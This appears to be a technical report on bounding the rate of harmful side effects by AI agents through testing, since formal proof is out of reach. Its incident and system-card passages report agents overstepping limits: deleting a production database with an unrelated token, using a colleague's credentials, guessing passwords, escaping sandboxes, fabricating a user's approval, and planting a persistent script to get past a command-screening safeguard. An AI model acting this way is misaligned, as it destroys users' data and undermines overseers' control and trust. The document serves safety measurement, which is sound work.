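# Statistical guarantees on side effects of learned agents that cannot be formally verified

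## Protected state, and why proofs about a learned agent fall short

A learned agent is a program in which a trained model, today usually a large language model, chooses actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending a request to another company's server. A side effect is a change the agent makes that its task did not call for. To guarantee against harmful side effects, one can try to prove from the agent's construction that they cannot happen. Without a proof, one can run the agent many times, count the harmful runs and compute an upper bound on their rate. This guarantee is weaker, but people rely on it because nobody has a proof for nearly every agent now in use.

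On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, the live one that its customers relied on. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had been given a task in a staging environment, which is a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The founder, Jer Crane, described a nine-second sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, searched for an access token, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The request deleted the volume (in effect, the disk) that held the production data, along with the backups on the same volume.

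Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. He wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers. Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that already existed but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make clear which kind to pick. The two accounts also differ on the backups. Crane's most recent usable copy was three months old, but Railway kept others offsite, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. By 27 April Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's recovery kept the permanent loss small, but in the meantime rental firms had no record of the customers at their counters.

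The agent's instructions already forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, but they did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such after-the-fact explanations are poor evidence about causes.

### Agent, environment, run

The *environment* is everything the agent can read or change, including files, databases, accounts, and services that other people operate. At any moment it is in some state *s*. The agent receives an observation, such as the contents of a file or the output of a command, and its *policy* assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything observed so far. The environment then moves to a new state. A *run* repeats this loop on one task, from the first input to the last action. The *agent* is the policy together with the ordinary software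 that passes the model's text to a command line or a web service.

*Protected state* is the part of the environment that the agent must leave unchanged while doing its task. For the PocketOS agent, it included the production volume and its backups. A *violation* is, roughly, a run in which the agent changes protected state without authorisation.

### The property one would like to prove

Program verification has had a tool for this for decades. A programmer who wants to prove a procedure correct writes down what the procedure should achieve and also what it may touch. The second part is the *frame condition*, or "modifies" clause. In the style of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, a procedure that cancels a booking might begin like this:

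```
method Cancel(b: Booking)
  modifies b
  ensures b.status == Cancelled
```

The first line names the procedure and its input. The second is the frame condition, which allows the procedure to write to the booking *b* and requires every other object that existed beforehand to stay unchanged. The third line states the task. Without the frame condition, a procedure that cancelled *b* and then deleted the rest of the table would count as correct. The checker reads the body of the procedure once and rejects the program if it finds a statement that might write outside *b*. If it accepts the program, the result holds for every booking and every state of the database.

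For an agent, the corresponding claim is that in every run, every action the agent takes leaves P(*s*), the protected part of state *s*, unchanged. Comparing only the start and end of a run would be cruder, because bookings that customers made during the run would count against the agent, and data that the agent deleted and then restored would go unnoticed.

The difficulty arises in writing the "modifies" clause. The software around the model is an ordinary program that a checker could handle, but it executes whatever text the model produces. A checker with no information about the model has to allow for any text, so the shortest clause it can accept contains everything the agent's credentials can reach. At PocketOS, that meant the whole Railway account. Shortening the list requires either taking away credentials or proving something about the model.

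Language models usually generate output by sampling each token (a word or fragment of a word) from a probability distribution. Softmax, the formula that produces these probabilities, never yields exactly zero. Unless the operator excludes unlikely tokens, every command short enough for the model to write has some chance of appearing, including the one that deletes the production volume. If the agent can reach the credentials, the claim that no run can delete the volume is therefore false, and no advance in verification will prove it. A claim that the rate of deletion is very low may still be true.

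### What verifiers can handle

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking whether a network's output stays within limits for every input in some set is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is in one of two modes, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, and no known method avoids exponential work in the worst case. Engineers still routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems, so the practical record is more informative than this worst-case result.

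Most current verifiers avoid the enumeration by pushing bounds through the network layer by layer. The bounds are sound, meaning that they always contain the true output, but they get looser with depth, so the tool then splits the input set into pieces and tries again. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven such tools fared in a competition whose networks ranged from 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier for which the easiest questions concerned a change to a single pixel, and its inclusion in the benchmark does not mean that anyone solved it. The benchmark for vision transformers, the closest relatives of a language model, used two networks of about 70,000 parameters, which its designers deliberately kept narrow and only two or three layers deep. In the language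 benchmark, a larger model had already turned the sentences into 30 numbers, and the proof covered only the classifier of some 4,000 parameters that read those numbers.

Research from 2026 disagrees somewhat about why transformers are hard to verify. In a transformer, attention lets each token draw on the others, weighting them by scores that pass through a softmax. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, attribute the difficulty to the softmax and show how to bound it as tightly as separate limits on each score allow. On small models that tell handwritten zeros from ones, their method raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8% at one setting of the permitted pixel change. With all ten digits, the share at the same setting rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. In a synthetic test, they certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, under 1% with 16, and none with 32 or more, while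 a coding agent's input commonly contains many thousands of tokens.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, traces the difficulty to the attention score rather than the softmax. The score is the product of a "query" computed from one token and a "key" computed from the token it attends to. One can compute the exact worst case efficiently if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard if the query can vary too, even with only two tokens. Ataei also proves that beyond a certain size of perturbation, even a good approximation is intractable in general. Everything an agent reads can vary, so better treatment of the softmax will not be enough. Ataei's certificates improve on the standard bounds for every attention head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty, but GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 and the certificates cover its heads one at a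 time.

Text adds another problem. A verifier can define a neighbourhood of an image by letting each pixel change slightly, but sequences of words have no comparable neighbourhood that it can work with, as *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) points out. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that verifying individual properties may become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Even so, most of the properties in this literature concern whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, and an agent could satisfy them while deleting the wrong volume every time.

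### The missing model of the environment

A frame condition for an agent concerns the world after the action, so a proof needs a description of how the world responds. The closest current practice is verifying neural controllers for machines. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical success, in which a network of five layers with 20 neurons each controls a car's acceleration. The tool CORA proves in about three seconds of computing that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds as the car ahead brakes. The proof is possible because a few equations describe the motion of both cars exactly and the starting positions lie in narrow ranges.

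Small changes make verification much harder. A spacecraft docking problem has only four state variables and linear equations of motion, but a somewhat larger controller and a horizon of 40 seconds. CORA could not settle it because the computed set of states that the craft might reach grew until it was useless, even though the simulated trajectories looked stable.

No such equations exist for a cloud provider. Two facts mattered at PocketOS. A token made for domains could delete volumes, and deleting a volume also deleted its backups. Crane ran production systems on Railway and did not know that the token could delete volumes. An engineer writing a formal model of Railway for him would quite likely have got that wrong, and the proof would still have succeeded. The model would also have been out of date within days, because Railway changed how deletion works after the incident. *A Three-Layer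 Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that shielding, a method that corrects an agent's unsafe actions while it runs, can guarantee safety only when the environment's dynamics are known, and for language-model agents they are not.

### Saying what is protected

In the booking example, the "modifies" clause is one word long, but it is hard to say what the clause should contain for the task "fix the credential mismatch in staging". The agent may presumably edit a configuration file and restart a service, and it will also write to logs and caches, which is acceptable. It is less clear whether the agent may issue a new credential, or revoke the old one if another service turns out to use it. The person who gave the task has probably not thought about this, and the answer may depend on what the agent finds.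 Bensalem and colleagues list the automatic translation of informal intent and policy into checkable rules as an open problem, despite some early attempts.

This obstacle is smaller for side effects than for "harm" in general. One can often at least list what must never change, and comparing two copies of a database shows whether it did. The list is harder to write when the task itself requires changing things one cares about.

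### The case for proof, and the reply

Some researchers think these obstacles are worth attacking directly. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers supply a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier that certifies the system against both. They make a serious argument against relying on tests. Testers can miss a flaw, and someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without its trigger. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its precautions within a day of release. Any conclusion from tests assumes that real use will resemble the tests, and that assumption is weaker if the system can tell the two apart. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the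 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, so the safest course is to run only systems that carry proofs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggested extracting the algorithm that a network has learned, writing it as a program and verifying the program instead of the network. The demonstration used a network that had learned to add, and the extracted program came with a Dafny proof that it adds all numbers correctly. The idea is attractive, but addition is far simpler than whatever a language model computes when it repairs a server.

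A proof is about symbols, and someone still has to establish that the symbols match the machine. Engineers used formal tools to check electronics for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the result covered only the logic of the design and gave no assurance about the landing. Critics also argue that proofs against the gravest threats under discussion, such as engineered viruses, would require models of the human body that biology cannot provide. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but finds that many papers substantially over-claim. Defenders answer that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, since engineers can design new ones with verification in mind.

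The critics' case is weaker for side effects on files and databases than for viruses. A database is already a symbolic object, and its behaviour follows from code that somebody could in principle model. But that code belongs to many companies and changes weekly, which is a less fundamental obstacle but still enough to prevent a proof today.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expected AI to take over the work of writing proofs, and they were right. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a proof-checking language and its library, certified a proof of 17 million lines that a mathematician at Anthropic had found with the company's AI, Claude. AI can therefore do much of the work of writing a proof once someone has stated the theorem. This should make verified software around agents far easier to produce, and it may help with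 neural networks where a proof of manageable size exists. But a prover cannot determine how Railway's servers behave or what Crane would have wanted left alone, and it cannot prove a claim that is false of the model in question.

The two sides are also closer than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because Dalrymple and colleagues count a sound upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification as a guarantee. They want that bound relative to an explicit world model, whereas a tester would derive it from a sample of runs.

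### What can be enforced now, and what remains

The environment can enforce some frame conditions without any knowledge of the model. An operating system can mount a directory read-only and then refuse every write to it, whatever text the model produces. This guarantee depends on whether the operating system is correct and whether the agent lacks the rights to remount the directory, which are both ordinary engineering questions. Narrow permissions can protect remote services in the same way. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project or to a single environment within it. If the agent had only had access to a staging token, Railway should have refused its request to delete a production volume.

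Delays also help. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that a user could undo them, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. The agent could still request a deletion, but a person would now have two days to notice. Unlike a delay, written instructions to the model are only what Crane called system prompts, "advisory, not enforcing". Techzine drew the same conclusion from the incident.

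Tools that check each action against rules while the agent runs fall between read-only mounts and written instructions. They can enforce only rules that someone has written down. Bensalem and colleagues survey several of these tools. Agent-C translates rules about the order of actions into logic and achieved perfect conformance on retail and airline tasks. AgentSpec stopped unsafe executions in over 90% of the coding cases its developers tried, though this figure is a measured rate.

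That leaves state that an agent must be able to write but should change only in some ways. For example, an agent that handles cancellations for a rental firm needs write access to the bookings table, so a read-only mount would not work. The firm can restrict the agent to one row per request and forbid it to delete anything, and a database will enforce both rules. But suppose a customer with two bookings writes that she no longer needs "the car for the weekend", and the agent cancels the wrong one. Access rules cannot prevent this error, because the permission, the command and the form of the change are the same as in a correct run, and the two runs differ only in whether the agent cancelled the booking she meant.

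A coding agent with write access to a repository is in the same position when it deletes a test that looked redundant, and so is an office assistant that tidies a shared calendar. Permissions can reduce these side effects but cannot eliminate them without also preventing the agent from doing its job, so it is worth combining permissions with a measured rate of side effects. The firm can still give the agent many cancellation requests for which the firm knows the right answers, compare the table before and after each run, and count the runs in which the wrong booking changed.

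## What counts as a violation, and the rate of what

To count the runs in which its agent changed the wrong booking, the rental firm needs a rule that classifies every recorded run as a violation or not. It also has to choose whether to report the rate per action, per run or per day, and which tasks to test on. These choices can change the published rate by a factor of a hundred even if the agent stays the same.

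### The indicator and its average

How a run goes depends on the task *x*, on the environment *e* (its starting state, plus whatever other people and programs do while the agent works) and on *w*, the random choices in the sampling of the model's text. The violation indicator V(*x*, *e*, *w*) equals 1 if the agent changes protected state without authorisation at any point in the run, and 0 otherwise. The violation rate is the expectation of this indicator over a stated distribution of *x*, *e* and *w*:

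*p* = E[V(*x*, *e*, *w*)]

Since V is either 0 or 1, *p* is the probability that a run contains a violation. A run in which the agent wrongly deletes fifty files counts once.

Suppose 1% of cancellation requests come from customers with two bookings, and the agent picks the wrong booking in 10% of those cases and never errs otherwise. Its violation rate is 0.1%, but it would be 5% on a test set in which half the customers have two bookings.

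Published figures can vary more than that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports on the model's use of credentials it should not have used. An automated classifier flagged no episodes in a fixed set of older training environments and 0.43% of episodes over the full training mix. In a separate evaluation, the agent met a login screen without having a password, and it tried to guess one in every run. The three figures do not count exactly the same behaviour, since the classifier flags only clear-cut cases, but much of the variation comes from the tasks.

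The indicator also doesn't measure how bad a violation is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model was about as likely to take a destructive action as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, but that its destructive actions tended to reach further, for example into shared databases rather than local code. One could replace V with the size of the loss and bound the average loss instead, but that is much harder to do from a sample, because a single enormous loss missing from the test can dominate the average. A workable compromise is to define a few severity classes and give each its own indicator and rate.

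### Changed compared with what

Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes an environment by its features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent may change some features, must not change others, which are locked, and does not know what the user wants for the rest. It treats the unknown features as locked unless the user says otherwise, and the paper shows how to choose the few questions most worth asking the user. A policy is safe if it never enters a state in which a locked feature differs from its initial value.

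Locked features are close to what this report calls protected state. For each feature in the unknown group, testers have to decide before the test begins whether the agent may change it. If two reviewers disagree about whether the agent may restart a service, the measured violation rate depends partly on which of them reads the transcript.

The initial value is a poor reference point when the world changes without the agent acting. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry person. An agent that loses points for any departure from the starting state has a reason to stop the person from eating. Customers' own bookings cause the same problem at the rental firm.

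One alternative is to compare the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, but this can also lead the agent to undo its own work. If the task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt that would have smashed it, the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have been smashed if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, starting from the state the agent has already reached. A tester who controls a copy of the database can do this directly by saving the state before each action and letting a second copy continue without that action, but on a live service nobody can rerun events without the agent.

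The same paper also offers a measure of how much a change matters. Let R(*s*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *s*, which is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if getting there takes longer, and 0 if it is impossible. If *s* is the actual state and *s′* the state under the comparison, the deviation is the average over all states *y* of

max(R(*s′*; *y*) − R(*s*; *y*), 0)

The reachability measure counts the options that an action destroyed and gives no credit for new ones. It assigns a small penalty to deleting a volume whose backups survive and a much larger one if the backups are deleted too. This partly fits the PocketOS case, but the PocketOS data was recovered, so the measure would assign almost no penalty to a deletion that left rental firms without customer records for days. It also doesn't account for whether the action was authorised, and the experiments used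 grid worlds small enough to enumerate. Reachability is more useful for assigning severity classes than for deciding whether a violation occurred.

### Per action, per run, per day

Suppose an agent commits a violation in one of every 10,000 actions, and each run has 100 actions. If violations are independent, the chance that a run contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰, or just under 1%. If they cluster so that each run has either 100 violations or none, the chance is only 0.01%. A tester who knows the rate per action but not how violations cluster can be sure only that the share of runs with a violation is at most 100 times that rate.

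Converting a rate per run to a rate per day is easier. The expected number of violations is the number of runs times *p*, whether or not the runs are independent. At one in a million per run, ten million runs a day give about ten violations a day. If the runs are independent, only about one day in 22,000 has none. If those ten million runs come from 500,000 users with 20 runs each, a user's chance of a violation is one in 50,000 on a given day and 0.5% over a year of 250 working days. These figures all describe the same agent, so a developer can make it sound safer by choosing which one to report.

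Counting violations by attempt or by scenario can change which model looks safer. Anthropic reports a test in which an automated attacker hid instructions in material that a computer-using agent would read, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two different scenarios, which is 0.07% of attempts but 14% of scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, five attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, so Opus 5 has the higher rate per attempt but the lower rate per scenario. Anthropic treats the difference in attempts as noise, which is right given such small numbers.

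A related choice is whether to count attempts. Anthropic describes several cases in which Fable 5.1 issued a command to get around a restriction and "auto mode", a safeguard that screens commands, blocked it. These cases are not violations by the definition used here, because nothing changed. That definition suits someone who wants the violation rate of the whole system with its safeguards running, but someone who plans to run the model without auto mode needs the rate of attempts.

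### Finding the violations

The most direct method is to compare the state before and after the run. *AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) does this in a simulated world of nine everyday apps, including shopping, payments and e-mail, with about a hundred fictitious residents. Each of its 750 tasks has tests on the final databases. Some check that the agent made the changes the user asked for, and others check for any other changes, which the paper calls collateral damage. The agent can reach the goal by any route. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so the headline score doesn't distinguish an agent that did too little from one that did too much. To get a violation rate, one has to count failures of the collateral damage tests separately.

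The alternatives are to check the log of the agent's actions for forbidden ones, or to have a judge, now usually another language model, decide from the record whether a violation occurred. None of these methods handles every case well.

An agent might overwrite a file and then restore it. The states before and after are identical, but the log contains both writes. Whether this should count as a violation depends on who was reading the file in the meantime. If a bookings table is empty for forty seconds, for example, customers may be unable to book. The overwrite counts under the definition above, which covers changes at any point in the run. A tester who prefers comparing states can still catch it by comparing after every write, which most databases make possible by logging their own changes.

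A check of the log can miss an authorised change that goes too far. Suppose the firm asks the agent to delete three test bookings, and it deletes everything with "test" in the notes, including the booking of a customer who wanted a test drive. The command in the log looks like what the firm asked for. Comparing states catches the error only if someone listed in advance which rows to delete, as the AppWorld designers did. A judge doesn't need this list, but it does need the user's actual words. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation that the user had never written. An automatic check that looked only for an approval in the log would have passed that run.

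An agent can also cause damage through other people or their systems. If it e-mails a supplier and the supplier then scraps an order, the harm is recorded in a database that the tester has no copy of. The log contains the message but not its consequence, so a judge has to guess. A subtler case comes from Anthropic's automated audits, in which one model plays out scenarios to probe another. Mythos 5 was supposed to create a pull request (a proposed code change) but found the usual tool blocked for security reasons. It located a colleague's access token and created the request under the colleague's name. The repository ended up almost exactly as the user wanted, but the log and the model's own reasoning show that it had no authority to use the token.

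Finally, some effects arrive after the run ends. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, so an agent that requests one leaves every volume intact at the end of its run. During an outage of the classifier that screens commands, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script that would execute anything added to a text file, and saved the trick for later sessions. No damage had occurred, and any damage would have come in a different run. The definition of a violation therefore needs a time window, such as "within seven days of the last action". A longer window can only raise the rate, but it also means a longer wait for the tester, except in a simulated environment where the tester can move the clock forward.

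A tester would do best to compare states against a written list of expected changes wherever a copy of the state exists, use the log for temporary changes and outgoing messages, and use the judge only for questions of authorisation.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge of any kind will miss some violations and flag some harmless runs. Let the sensitivity *s* be the probability that it flags a run that contains a violation, and let *f* be the probability that it flags a run that does not. The tester sees only the flags, whose rate is

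*q* = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

With no false alarms this reduces to *q* = *s* · *p*, so *p* = *q*/*s*. Dividing an upper bound on the flagged rate by *s* therefore gives an upper bound on the violation rate. If *s* = 0.8 and ten of 10,000 runs contain a violation, the judge flags about eight, and a tester who reports 0.08% understates the violation rate by a fifth. If the upper confidence bound on the flagged rate is 0.1% (the next section shows how to compute one), the bound on the violation rate is 0.1% / 0.8 = 0.125%.

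The correction is mild if *s* really is 0.8. To find out, a tester has to show the judge runs that certainly contain violations, usually by planting some. If the judge catches 40 of 50, the estimate is 0.8, but a 95% lower confidence bound on *s* is only about 0.68, and the cautious tester divides by that and gets 0.147%. (Both bounds can fail, so anyone who wants 95% confidence overall should compute each at 97.5%.)

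Planted violations also tend to be blatant. A judge might catch 95% of deleted tables but only 20% of wrongly chosen bookings, so its overall sensitivity depends on how common each kind of violation is, which nobody knows. Dividing the bound by the lowest sensitivity for any kind of violation is always safe, but in this example it makes the bound five times as large.

False alarms do a different kind of damage. Suppose *f* is 0.1%. An agent that never harms anything still produces flags in 0.1% of runs, and after division by 0.8 the bound settles at 0.125% however many runs the tester adds. If *f* is known, one can solve the equation for *p*, as Rogan and Gladen did for medical screening in 1978:

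*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If 0.3% of runs are flagged, this gives a violation rate of 0.25%. But to support a claim of one in a million by subtraction, the tester must know the false-positive rate *f* to within about one in a million, which takes millions of runs known to be harmless.

Having a person read every flagged run is far less work. In the example of 10,000 runs, the judge would flag about eight violations and ten harmless runs, and a person could read those eighteen transcripts in a morning. Finding the violations the judge missed would mean reading the other 9,982. This is a good reason to tune an automatic judge for sensitivity and have people remove the false alarms. Anthropic instead built its credential classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. That suits comparisons between models, but it means the 0.43% above probably leaves out some real cases.

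### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure now

Both companies publish a system card, a long safety report, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own use of its agent Codex. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found it significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss or making unauthorised transactions, in realistic work environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly agentic ones (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

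A user cannot work out from a ratio such as "half as many flags" how many violations to expect per day. Sensitivity cancels out of the ratio if the judge is equally good at catching both models' violations, but false alarms do not. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1%, a model whose true rate is a tenth of its predecessor's, 0.01% against 0.1%, still gets 60% as many flags, so when flags halve, the true rate may have fallen by more than half. The ratio can also overstate the improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the judge relies on that text, it is less sensitive to the newer model's violations, and some of the drop in flags comes from violations it missed.

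*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's latest figures, which come from more than 1,800 scenarios. Anthropic ran them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that the agent is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 reached for credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be chance, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is only about four scenarios. None of these is a violation rate in ordinary use, since most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, and reading a file outside the sandbox doesn't change the file.

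The June card for Mythos 5 reports a test that comes closer to measuring side effects. Anthropic collected internal sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, in which a Claude model had acted destructively without adequate authorisation, for example by deleting files or altering production databases. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and let different models continue for up to eight actions, with Opus 4.7 simulating most of the environment's responses. Opus 4.7 also scored the actions from 0 to 10, without seeing the model's reasoning or commentary. Mythos 5 scored worse than Opus 4.8, and the difference was statistically significant.

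This design produces plenty of destructive actions to compare, which random sampling would not. But it only estimates how a model behaves once it is in a situation where it might act destructively. The violation rate also depends on how often a model gets into such situations, and a model that avoids them does not score better under this design. Models are also more likely to act destructively when they continue their own sessions, so Anthropic averages over sessions from several models to reduce this selection effect.

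Anthropic flagged 1–2% of sessions. In its September card, it reported that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These rates are not directly comparable because a completion is one response from the model and a session contains many. At a hundred completions per session, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that as many as 1% of sessions contain a circumvention. The figures also count different behaviour in different models, so they do not show whether the agents improved.

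An older test comes closest to measuring the violation rate as defined here. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes scenarios in which the agent is partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects, with time running short and no human to ask. Another model simulates the production systems. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases. In a further 0.5% it was ineffective, meaning it gave up without looking properly for a safe way to finish. Reporting the second number is good practice, because an agent that refuses every task has a violation rate of zero.

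The description of the test does not give the number of runs. A rate of 0.3% could be three runs in 1,000 or thirty in 10,000, and the larger test would support a much tighter bound.

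## Upper bounds from counting violations in independent runs

For the 0.3% measured on Mythos Preview, the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.77% if the test had 1,000 runs and 0.41% if it had 10,000. The Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, computes these bounds from only the number of runs and the number of violations.

### What the tester has to assume

The tester must draw every run independently from one fixed distribution of tasks, environments and random choices, and must keep the agent the same throughout. At the rental firm, this would mean picking each cancellation request at random from a large archive, restoring the database before every run and starting the agent with an empty memory. The agent includes its system prompt, tools and sampling settings as well as the model's weights, so if the provider updates the model halfway through, the tester has two short tests of two different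 agents. (The next section deals with runs that are not independent.)

Each run then resembles a toss of a biased coin that shows a violation with probability *p*, and the number *K* of violations in *n* runs follows the binomial distribution:

P(*K* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* runs contain violations. The formula does not depend on the model's size or training, so it also applies to agents that cannot be formally verified.

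### When no run contains a violation

A run has no violations with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* runs have none with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 3,000 runs, this probability is 74% if the violation rate is 0.01%, 5% if it is 0.1%, and less than one in a trillion if it is 1%. A test with no violations therefore rules out a rate of 1% but leaves 0.01% plausible.

The upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have a small probability α, usually 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = α gives

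*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

With 3,000 runs and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. The *rule of three* approximates the 95% bound as 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Medical statisticians have used this formula for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who claimed zero mortality because nobody had died in their series of operations. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use it to choose the size of a trial. Up to 31% of patients on one cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and all keep their hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence, so seven patients are enough for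 a pilot study. By the same formula, a tester who wants to show a violation rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence needs 2,995 runs without a violation.

It is easy to use the wrong *n*. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tests a checker on 209 deliberately broken programs and 62 sound ones, and the checker accepted none of the broken ones. An earlier version divided by all 271 programs and reported that the checker wrongly accepts at most 1.4% of broken programs. An outside reviewer pointed out that only broken programs can be wrongly accepted, and dividing by 209 raised the bound to 1.8%. The rental firm could make the same mistake. If only 30 of its 3,000 clean runs involve customers with two bookings, the 0.1% bound is correct for the whole mix of requests, but the bound for customers with two bookings is 9.5%.

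### When some runs do

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to any count. After *k* violations, the bound is the largest violation rate at which a count of *k* or fewer would still have probability at least α. Suppose the firm finds two violations in 10,000 runs. A count of two or fewer has probability 68% if the true rate is 0.02%, 12% if it is 0.05%, and 5% if it is 0.063%, so the 95% upper bound is 0.063%. The bound would have been 0.030% with no violations, 0.047% with one, and 0.170% with ten. A spreadsheet can compute it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, where *n* is the number of runs.

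*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the upper bound is below the true violation rate with probability under α, for any true rate and any number of runs. The bound is below the true rate only if the count of violations is so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower has probability under α. The probability of getting such a count is therefore under α.

Because violation counts are whole numbers, the upper bound usually falls below the true rate in fewer than the nominal 5% of tests. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that the matching lower bound also fails less often than its nominal rate. At a true rate of 0.06%, the upper bound from 10,000 runs is too low only when the count is zero or one, which happens in 1.7% of tests. At any true rate below 0.03%, it is never too low, because even a test with no violations gives a bound of 0.03%.

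### Hoeffding, Chernoff and Bernstein

Papers on machine learning often use more general inequalities, which also cover graded losses, such as a severity score between 0 and 1 for each run. The best known is Hoeffding's. If *m* is the average loss observed in the test, then with probability at least 1 − α the true average is at most

*m* + √(ln(1/α) / (2*n*))

For two violations in 10,000 runs, *m* is 0.02% and the square root is 1.22%, so the bound is 1.24%, about twenty times the Clopper-Pearson figure. The 1.22% margin does not depend on how many violations the tester observes.

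The Chernoff bound in its relative-entropy form is much tighter. It measures how far the observed average *m* lies from a candidate rate *p* by

*h*(*m*, *p*) = *m* ln(*m*/*p*) + (1 − *m*) ln((1 − *m*)/(1 − *p*))

If the true rate is *p*, an average of *m* or lower has probability at most exp(−*n* · *h*). The Chernoff bound is the largest *p* for which this expression is at least α. In the example, it is 0.077%. When a test finds no violations, the expression equals (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the Chernoff bound equals the exact one. Replacing *h* with the smaller quantity 2(*p* − *m*)² gives Hoeffding's formula. This loosens the bound only slightly for rates near one half, but in the example 2(*p* − *m*)² is more than 400 times smaller than *h*.

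The empirical Bernstein bound uses the spread of the observed losses. In the version that Maurer and Pontil (2009) proved in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, the true average is at most

*m* + √(2*S* ln(2/α) / *n*) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3(*n* − 1))

where *S* is the sample variance. The three terms come to 0.020%, 0.038% and 0.086%, so the bound is 0.144%.

| 95% upper bound from 10,000 runs | No violations | Two violations |
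|---|---|---|
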